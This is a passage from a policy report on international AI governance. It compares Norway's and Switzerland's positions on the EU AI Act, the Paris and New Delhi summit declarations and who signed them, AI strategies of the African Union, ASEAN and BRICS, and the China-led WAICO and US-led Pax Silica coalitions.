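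Formally, Norway can refuse a law at the fourth step. Curtice and colleagues count one use of this veto, a refusal in 2011 to adopt a postal directive, which the next Norwegian government withdrew. According to the Norway chapter of Barnard and colleagues' study, the country has never used the veto. The two sources probably differ over whether a withdrawn refusal counts. Both say Norway avoids using the veto because the EU could cut off part of its market access in response. Lobbying friendly member states may work better than any formal channel.

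The AI Act is going through this process. In June 2025 the Norwegian government published a bill to bring the Act into Norwegian law, and aimed to have it in force by late summer 2026. In July 2026 the EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules, which changed the text Norway has to copy shortly before that target date. Norway had no vote on that change either. Delays are common, with about 600 EU laws waiting for a decision on whether they belong in the EEA.

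Norwegians can still benefit from AI Act rules that their government could not have imposed alone, because a company that already follows the Act in Sweden has little reason to build a different product for Norway. Norway also signed the Council of Europe treaty in its own right. It chose the treaty's stricter option for private companies, which adds little burden if the AI Act is coming anyway.

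Ulf Sverdrup and Nick Sitter, who wrote the Norway chapter, think Norway's arrangement with the EU has been politically stable because it limits conflict between supporters and opponents of membership. They now see it as a growing liability because the EU is expanding into security, health and crisis management, and Norway has to negotiate its participation in each new area separately.

### Switzerland: its own rules and its own summit

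Switzerland is outside the EEA and has a set of separate agreements with the EU. A package negotiated in 2025 would let Swiss experts comment on laws that Switzerland has to adopt, again without a vote, but it still needs ratification and a Swiss referendum, probably in 2027. AI is not among the subjects on which Switzerland follows EU law. Curtice and colleagues name AI and financial services as areas where Switzerland has kept an autonomy that Norway lacks.

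In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe treaty and to change existing laws sector by sector where the treaty requires it, instead of copying the AI Act. It planned to open consultation on draft legislation by the end of 2026. Switzerland signed the treaty in March 2025 but had not ratified it by late October 2026. Like San Marino, Switzerland can do more than Germany to bring the treaty into force.

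Switzerland's autonomy is limited, because a Swiss company that sells an AI system in the EU must follow the AI Act for that system. Managing the country's relationship with the EU also takes a lot of work. The Swiss ambassador to Britain told a parliamentary committee that "being outside of the EU is a painful process most of the time".

Switzerland has had more success as a meeting place. It attended the Bletchley summit, which Norway did not, and joined the ministers' statement at Seoul. It is also due to host the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. A host can choose the topics and write the first draft of the joint statement, as Britain did in 2023. As a neutral country with no frontier developer, Switzerland may find it easier than Britain to bring American and Chinese officials together, although it will have less technical expertise to offer them.

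### What rejoining would change

Curtice and colleagues compare four closer relationships that Britain could seek with the EU, and conclude that only rejoining would give it a real say over the EU rules it accepts. For AI, a customs union would leave British policy much as it is, and a deal like Switzerland's might too. EEA membership would bring in the AI Act without giving Britain a vote on EU rules, which is probably the worst of the four options for a country with its AI industry. Rejoining would bring in the Act and give Britain a vote as large as France's, but Britain would lose the right to sign some AI treaties for itself. The EU would have to consider an application to rejoin but could refuse it.

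This finding is about EU rules, but Britain's influence over AI has come largely from other sources. If Britain were in the EU, it could keep its institute and its intelligence ties, and it would also have a vote on the law that the AI Office enforces. It would mainly lose the freedom to regulate less than the EU does, or differently, though a committee of its parliament now thinks that Britain regulates too little.

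The scores in the table are judgements based on the record up to December 2026. Ireland represents the EU members because it is small enough to depend on the bloc.

| Part of influence | Ireland (EU member) | United Kingdom | Norway | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending the meetings | Medium: at Bletchley, but in the network of institutes only through the EU | High: called the first summit and chairs the G20 in 2027 | Low: absent from Bletchley and the network | High: at Bletchley and Seoul, and host in 2027 |
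| Influence over the text | High for EU law, through its vote and 14 members of Parliament; low elsewhere | High for the summit it hosted; very low for EU law | Low: experts and comments, but no vote | Medium: its own voice on treaties, none on the AI Act |
| Power to block | Medium: needs allies in the Council | Low: refused to sign in Paris in 2025, and the others went ahead | Low: has a veto that could cost it market access | Low: can stay out of a text but rarely stop it |
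| Power to make firms comply | High: through the AI Office | Low: testing depends on the companies' consent | Medium: through the AI Act, once it applies in the EEA | Low: a small market and no general AI law |

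## 2025 and early 2026: the Paris and New Delhi declarations

France, which hosted the third summit, moved the series' focus away from frontier AI. In the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a note to its EU partners, the French government proposed five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The risks it named included misinformation, bias, malicious use and a wider digital divide, but not a loss of human control. France wanted a consensus that included every region, and paid "specific attention" to the needs of the Global South, the poorer countries that the first two summits had mostly left out.

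### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the text of the summit's declaration that EU governments approved, which is nearly identical to the final version. The declaration's six priorities were wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, better jobs, environmental sustainability and closer international coordination.

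Some of the signatories also launched a platform to fund and support public-interest AI. Others planned to work with the International Energy Agency on an observatory for AI's energy use, and to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. It mentions neither the risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul nor the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition had come out the month before.

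China, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration. Counts of the signatories differ, probably mostly because some signed late. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, the Law Gazette 60 governments plus the two unions, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* 64 signatories in all.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

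The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, government minister Twycross (2025) objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, a spokesman for the prime minister denied that Britain was following Washington.

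The US government gave no official reason for not signing the Paris declaration. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* cites reports that American officials disliked the wording, which included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Most accounts infer the reason from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four aims: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making sure workers benefit. He argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but only if innovators were free to take risks. VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* quotes his warning that overregulation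 would deter them. He said countries would win the future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times (2025)). He also criticised European regulation and warned against working with China.

This case assumes that the prize for coming first is large and the shared risk is small. In the RAND model, those are the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thought catastrophe was more likely could accept everything Vance said about growth and still want an agreement. His administration also did not oppose all government intervention, since 16 months later it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

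### Criticism of the wider agenda

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and said international talks needed to deal more fully with AI's growing security risks. This was the main complaint of people worried about catastrophe, who saw models improving quickly while the one regular meeting of governments on the subject had turned to other topics.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also thought governments had missed an opportunity, but they disagreed with other critics about what it was. They welcomed the move away from "AI safety" as the main frame, so the hosts could claim support for a broader agenda even among their critics.

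In its defence, France argued that governments had both to get the full benefit of AI and to make sure that people developed and used it responsibly, and that only an inclusive process could do both. This is a good argument for adding topics, but it does not explain why the statement had to drop the work on thresholds, since it could have added a seventh priority to its six.

### New Delhi, February 2026

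India went further in the same direction. In December 2025 an Indian minister, Jitin Prasada, said people should judge the next summit by the lives it improved, not by the number of declarations it produced, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office. The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first of the series in a developing country and drew tens of thousands of people, compared with about 150 at Bletchley.

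India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, which has seven themes. Each comes with at least one voluntary initiative.

| Theme | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | The Global AI Impact Commons, which helps countries copy successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
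| Science | A network of research institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The endorsers only "take note" of most of these. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. CEPA's *AI Summitry*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. The phrase "human rights", which was in the Paris statement, is missing too.

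Companies made two separate pledges in New Delhi. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes one of them, which was to work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for under-represented languages and cultures. This has some value for safety, because safeguards can be weaker in some languages than in others, but it is a much smaller commitment than the Seoul promise to halt.

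Reviews of the New Delhi summit were mixed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments" and reported that some people were disappointed because they had hoped middle powers would gain more say. Amnesty wanted countries to back global commitments with domestic law, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*.

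### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

India published the declaration a day later than expected and kept collecting names afterwards, which is why reports give different totals.

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | More than 70 signatories | India's IT minister, in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) |
| 21 February | 86 countries and two organisations, or 88 in all | Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) |
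| 24 February | 91 in all, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined | IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) |
| Final official list | 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development | India's Ministry of External Affairs |

The final list of countries endorsing the New Delhi declaration includes the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The United States endorsed it without changing its position on regulation. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary, and notes that American officials used the summit to promote exports of chips, cloud services and models.

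Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the Paris statement because it considered the text too vague on governance and too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text is vaguer and weaker on both. Perhaps ministers saw less reason to object to a text with so few demands. But Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, which makes its 2025 denial that it was following the American lead less convincing.

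### Did support widen as content thinned?

CEPA argues that the New Delhi declaration attracted so many governments because it required little of them. The four summits provide some evidence for this.

| Text | Signatories | Words on catastrophic risk | Dated promises | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To meet again in 2024 | None |
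| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 and the EU | "Severe risks" from two named capabilities (ministers) | An "ambition" to propose risk thresholds by the Paris summit | None, but the institutes agreed to cooperate on testing |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | None on safety | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund | None | None | None, but a shared collection of testing tools |

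China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, the most specific text on severe risks, while the New Delhi declaration, the least specific, has the most signatories. However, four summits are not many, and the signatory counts exaggerate the trend. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while India welcomed almost anyone. Only six EU members signed the Bletchley Declaration under their own names, compared with all 27 in New Delhi. The other 21 account for a third of the net increase from 28 countries to 90, although the EU had already signed for them in 2023. Nigeria agreed to the Bletchley text but is not on the New Delhi list.

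Paris does not fit the pattern well either. Its statement had less on catastrophic risk than earlier ones, yet the United States and Britain did not sign it. It was more demanding in other ways, with references to market concentration, human rights and sustainability, and the United States seems to have objected to that kind of content. It is therefore more accurate to say that hosts gained signatures by removing whatever the major powers disliked, which by 2026 included language on both safety and inclusion.

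The declarations never imposed binding duties, and the later ones also dropped the earlier shared description of the danger. When the United States and China both agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, each learned a little about how the other saw the risk. Their signatures in New Delhi gave neither country such information, so they do nothing to help rivals in a stag hunt trust each other.

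### What most states want from cooperation

One reply to this criticism is that only a few rich countries prioritized catastrophic risk, while most governments want computing power, skills and useful applications. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted a resolution in July 2024 on closing the AI gap for developing countries. Some of those countries had also suspected that talk of safety was a way to deny them access to the technology. A government with no frontier developer can do little about a company in California losing control of an AI system, but it can train nurses to use a diagnostic tool.

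At the leaders' session in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented AI as a way to serve welfare instead of power. Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026) records that he also called for transparent, "glass-box" safety rules, so the host saw development and safety as compatible.

But the declaration contains no firm promises about access, which it should contain if access was the real priority. No government committed to paying for computing power, sharing a model or training a set number of people. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, ask whether the Global AI Impact Commons will be useful or will join a long list of neglected international projects. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, go further and describe a continuing bargain in which countries of the Global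 South offer their resources, land and populations to help others scale up AI.

The list of endorsers also does not prove demand in the poorest countries. By a count of the official list, 12 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria and South Africa did not, though some of the countries missing from the list may not have sent a delegation. The African Union Commission, which had signed in Paris, is not on the list either.

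### How the EU prepared its position

The EU endorsed both declarations as a bloc, which required the European Commission to consult the member states first. On 2 December 2024, the governments authorised the Commission to negotiate the Paris declaration. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Commission then took drafts to three meetings of national telecoms officials in January, invited written comments and presented a version revised in response. All 27 governments approved it on 6 February. In a statement published with the result, Italy said it had too few details about the platform for public-interest AI and reserved the right to decide later whether to join.

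The New Delhi timetable was tighter. In a notice of 15 January 2026, the Commission announced that it intended to take part, and officials were due to discuss it a week later. On 10 February they received the "revised" draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later the Council circulated the same wording for approval. The Council's *Summary Record* (2026) shows that the EU's ambassadors cleared it on 18 February without discussion, on a list of routine items. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen then endorsed it for the EU.

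This procedure gives a small member state an early look at the text and a chance to object, while the Commission negotiates on its behalf. Malta also gives up little under it, because it could still sign the New Delhi text in its own name, which it could not do with the Council of Europe treaty.

It is much harder to show that the procedure changed the declaration. Apart from the list of endorsers, the draft of 10 February differs from the final text only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. For example, "In complimentarily with" became "In complementarity with". Any influence the EU had on the substance must therefore have come before that draft.

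There are signs that the EU tried to influence the New Delhi declaration. Bertuzzi (2026), in *How India's AI summit prompted EU unease over new governance structures*, reports that the EU was at first uneasy about commitments implied in the draft and thought that India's proposed new bodies would largely duplicate the UN's. The final text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and places the summit's work alongside existing initiatives, as the EU would have wanted. But the United States had its own reasons to want voluntary language. Without the earlier drafts, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the EU or the United States asked for it, or whether India chose it.

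Other changes seem closer to American preferences than to European ones. In December 2025, two of India's themes were "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". By 10 February, they had become "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group, a consultancy, reports in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". It suspects external pressure but does not say from whom. The final text does not contain the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", to which American officials had reportedly objected in Paris.

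The EU had endorsed both words in Paris, along with AI based on human rights, but a year later it accepted a declaration that included none of them. Bertuzzi expected Brussels to sign to avoid tension with an important trading partner, but not to back the new initiatives. DGA Group reports that the EU did withhold support from some of them. This kept the EU out of projects it did not want but did not change the declaration's wording.

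## 2024 to 2026: blocs in Africa and Asia, BRICS, and coalitions led by China and the United States

The EU was the only regional bloc to endorse the New Delhi declaration. The African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League have their own AI texts, but none has a law that binds AI companies across its region. In 2026 their members also had to decide how to respond to two new non-regional groupings, one led by China that offers training and technology to developing countries, and one led by the United States that protects the supply of chips and the other inputs AI depends on.

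### The African Union

Ministers from the African Union's 55 members endorsed a continental AI strategy in Ghana in July 2024. Governments are meant to build up infrastructure, skills and research, work with industry and with each other, and reduce the risks. Okolo and Raji describe four kinds of risk in the strategy:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water
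- system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge

None of these matches the loss of control or the help with biological weapons that worried governments at Bletchley and Seoul.

The strategy is only advice. Even if two-thirds of the members voted to adopt a treaty as the next step, it would bind only those that ratified it. Such a treaty could also take years to come into force. Members adopted the union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification.

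Acting together has helped African states get into meetings. The G20, whose only African member was South Africa, made the African Union a permanent member in September 2023. There is no clear evidence yet that the African Union's seat has changed the wording of any text on AI.

The African Union's strategy came two months after the Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty, too late to serve as a negotiating position. Schwab and colleagues point out that none of the 11 non-member states in the treaty negotiations were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

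### ASEAN

ASEAN's digital ministers launched a voluntary guide to AI governance in Singapore in February 2024. It sets out seven principles for companies, including transparency, fairness and security, and advises them on how closely a person should supervise each system. A 2025 supplement on generative AI, also voluntary, covers deepfakes, testing and incident reporting.

The EU had hoped ASEAN would adopt something closer to the AI Act. Reuters reported in October 2023 that European officials had toured Asia to promote similar rules, while ASEAN was showing technology companies a draft of its looser guide. The final version was still looser than the European law. Several ASEAN governments would probably have rejected the European model on their own, so it is hard to know how much difference the association made beyond giving them a common alternative.

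Singapore gained more from the ASEAN guide than other members did, because the guide closely follows the framework Singapore had written for its own companies. A country of about 6 million people supplied the template for a region of nearly 700 million. Consensus was not very hard to reach because the guide is voluntary, so other members had little reason to object to it or to change their own policies. Vietnam passed its own binding AI law in December 2025, which the guide neither required nor prevented.

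### The Arab League and BRICS

The Arab League's founding pact of 1945 made unanimous decisions binding on every member and majority decisions binding only on those that accepted them. The League's AI strategy and ethics charter set out common aims, but neither obliges a member to pass a law, and the League has no regulator that could apply them to a company.

Countries that shared a strategy chose different partners in 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the American-led declaration on supply chains, while Sudan signed the treaty for China's new organisation, which Saudi Arabia and Egypt did not join.

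BRICS has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its leaders decide by consensus. In a non-binding statement issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for wider access to the technology, and defended each country's right to make its own rules.

BRICS leaders discussed AI again in Delhi in September 2026. Anna Sytnik (2026), in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, reports that they reaffirmed the Rio statement and planned a training platform, a network of start-up incubators, an innovation fund and a research repository. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian council of experts on BRICS, notes that the leaders welcomed Shanghai's annual AI conference but did not mention the international organisation that China had founded there in July.

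Seven of the 11 BRICS members had signed up to that organisation: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not. China could have won the bloc's endorsement under a majority rule, but the need for consensus probably prevented it. The drafts that would prove this are not public.

### What members do at home

A bloc's advice has an effect only if its members act on it, and two studies from 2026 examine what members have done. In one, Okolo and Raji reviewed policies in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania and compared them with the AI Act and the OECD principles. They counted 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, fewer than a quarter of the African Union's members.

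The review connects these countries' weak influence over rules to their weak position in the technology. In Africa, 37% of people have internet access, compared with 67% worldwide. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and China and the United States together hold about 84% of AI patents. Because the review relies on documents and published statistics, it shows that exclusion and lack of resources occur together, but it cannot show how much taking part in the negotiations would achieve for a country that still lacked the computing power.

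Schwab and colleagues took a narrower question and a stricter method. They went through the legal and policy texts of 20 jurisdictions provision by provision, asked local experts to check the results, and recorded confirmed gaps as well as rules. Few of the provisions were binding, and the details help to explain why the rules have so little force over developers:

- Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI.
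- Prohibitions dealt with what people do with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do, so the authorities usually have to wait for harm.
- Eleven jurisdictions had something on all four of the study's subjects, but only five had more than one provision on each.
- Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found.

The studies differ on Kenya and Nigeria. Okolo and Raji criticise a Nigerian bill from 2023 for having no risk levels and few detailed requirements, and cite critics who find a Kenyan bill hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues count the two countries' drafts among the most demanding for developers in their sample. They may have assessed different drafts, since their research ended a year later.

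A map of legal texts cannot show whether anyone enforces them. Schwab and colleagues also leave out policies on computing power, skills and local languages, which they acknowledge are more urgent for many governments. They conclude that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but can close gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. Regional blocs could make this cheaper by sharing definitions and the evaluation staff that few small states can afford by themselves.

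### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and a 13-point plan for global AI governance. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding treaty (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). They included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). No G7 or EU country signed (The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*).

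More states signed over the following weeks. Brunei, Vietnam, Togo, Iran and Sudan did so on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August China counted 38 founding members. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was considering an invitation.

UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table." President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and promised to work with ASEAN, the Arab League and the African Union (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας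 στην AI* (2026)).

Sytnik describes the treaty using the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. WAICO is open to every state and deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to coordinate technical standards, train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. The secretariat is in Shanghai.

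In a council of 38, a two-thirds majority of all members would be 26 votes, so 13 states could block a decision. At least 12 of the signatories belong to the African Union. If they all ratified and voted together, they would need only one ally to block a proposal that China supported. No African state has comparable power over the AI Act or the summit declarations.

However, Sytnik argues that equal votes in the council do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions, and the country that hosts the secretariat is well placed to do that work. The treaty has no permanent scientific panel and no compulsory arbitration. WAICO may accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any one donor's share and no public register of gifts. A Chinese company could in principle pay for much of the work on standards that would later apply to its own products.

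### WAICO's legal status

China was the first of the 38 founders to ratify the treaty, after a vote in the standing committee of its parliament (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's government approved the treaty in November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

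It is less clear whether the treaty was in force by December. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the treaty takes effect and the date of the Russian decree. It is more likely the date of the decree, because Russia still had to tell China that it had accepted the treaty. Many other founders had not finished ratifying when Sytnik wrote in the autumn.

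Even so, WAICO had two acceptances within five months, while the Council of Europe treaty had one after two years. The comparison favors WAICO, because joining it does not oblige a government to regulate AI at home.

### How different is it?

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI bodies and texts in June, a month before the signing. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored how strongly each founding text stresses certain principles, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of the scores into an index:

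orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated the breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all states.

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as planned | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 |
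| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| ASEAN guide | 0.0 | 0.33 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| Council of Europe treaty | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would take a position that no existing organisation holds. Western-led bodies tend to select members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. Regional strategies in the Global South put development first but are open only to neighbouring states. WAICO would put development first and admit any state, whatever its political system. Only China's own 2023 initiative, which is a statement and not an organisation, scored similarly.

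UNESCO's recommendation holds nearly the same position as the 2023 initiative. It is just as open and scores only half a point lower, the smallest step in the coding, so one different judgement about one principle would make their scores equal.

The index also treats safety as the opposite of development. A text that stressed all five principles fully would score +1, on the same side as WAICO, while one that ignored all five would score 0, like ASEAN's guide. The index is therefore a weak measure of how seriously a body takes safety, and what the body can do is a better one.

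The researchers also gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional structure, because in June it had no charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules or defined membership beyond a bare outline. The July treaty supplied most of these, but WAICO still has almost no record to judge.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched its coalition, Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), in December 2025. Its members want to secure the supply of semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing for AI, and to depend less on suppliers who could use that dependence against them. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, eight other governments attended the launch, but the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates did not sign at the time. Both have since joined.

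Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the coalition, explained its purpose in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He wants the United States to win the AI race by having the best technology, making American-led systems "the global default" and securing the supply chains. China is therefore the rival, even when the coalition's texts don't mention it.

The coalition grew quickly. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, and reports that 35 economies signed a separate statement on AI opportunity in June 2026. He lists criticisms that the initiative is not binding, lacks focus, centres on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

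### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of them, Australia, India, Japan and the United States, make up the Quad, which agreed on its own AI partnership the same month.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree to protect two things:

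- **Sensitive technologies.** These are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage, or if their misuse could endanger the signatories.
- **Critical infrastructure.** This covers the ports, transport, energy and communications networks that the supply chains rely on, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

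The signatories say they will cooperate in enforcing their existing national policies and set up working groups, but the text contains no list of controlled products, no penalties and no deadline. The five proposed groups would cover innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. Officials discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

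Real restrictions come from national law. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). A Gulf state that hosts such data centres has to take the rule into account even if it had no part in writing it. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "exclusive groupings" in AI (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026, gives a similar account).

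### Where the EU stands in Pax Silica

EU countries have joined Pax Silica both individually and through the bloc. The June list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes the EU as well as Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden. The other 22 members were represented only through the EU at that point. EU countries could not join both ways under the Council of Europe treaty, which the EU joined in place of its members. Pax Silica's texts are only declarations, so they do not raise the same problem of whether the EU or its members have the legal power to sign.

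The Netherlands has a good reason to want its own seat. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides on export licences for those machines. Malta has nothing comparable to bargain with and gains more from the EU's seat.

Neither the EU nor any of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories plan to set up the working groups among themselves. Britain, which is outside the EU, will take part, but the EU and its members may later have to accept or reject standards they did not help to write.

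### Members on both sides

The new coalitions have divided every bloc except the EU and, so far, the African Union. The table lists only members named in news reports and official statements, so WAICO may have more members than it shows.

| Grouping | In WAICO, as signatories | In Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | At least 12 members, including Ethiopia, South Africa and Togo | None on the June list |
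| ASEAN | Brunei, Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam | Philippines, Singapore |
| Arab League | Sudan | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| BRICS | Seven of 11 members | India, United Arab Emirates |
| EU | None | The EU and at least five members |

ASEAN's common guide covers how companies should supervise AI systems, but not whether members should buy chips from the United States or training from China, and members are divided on that choice. The ten or so governments might have obtained better terms by negotiating with either power together, but members as different as Laos and Singapore would have had to agree on what they wanted.

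Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the treaty for the Chinese-led WAICO in July. WAICO allows its members to join both, but according to Sytnik, the United States has drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning was a draft when she wrote, and no procedure for expulsion existed. If the United States carries it out, small states will no longer be able to take both courses from Beijing and chips from American companies.

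### What a small state gets

A regional bloc pools its members' votes and, if it can make law, their markets. A technology coalition offers its members something they lack, largely on terms set by the country that has it.

| | Regional bloc | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a small state gets | A say in common positions; in the EU, a vote on binding law | One vote, training and joint projects | A better chance of access to American technology and investment |
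| Who sets the terms | The members, by vote or consensus | The members formally, with China as host and main supplier | Mostly the United States |
| Main danger | A rule it dislikes, or a text too weak to matter | Dependence on Chinese technology and standards | Loss of access when American policy changes |
| Power over AI companies | Strong in the EU, very weak elsewhere | None | Only through members' own laws, above all US export controls |

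For a country such as Togo, training places and a vote in Shanghai may be worth more in the next few years than the African Union's strategy, which offers nothing comparable. Among the blocs, only the EU can make companies comply. The African Union and ASEAN each have more people than the EU but lack this power, because a bloc also needs common rules and buyers whom companies are unwilling to lose.

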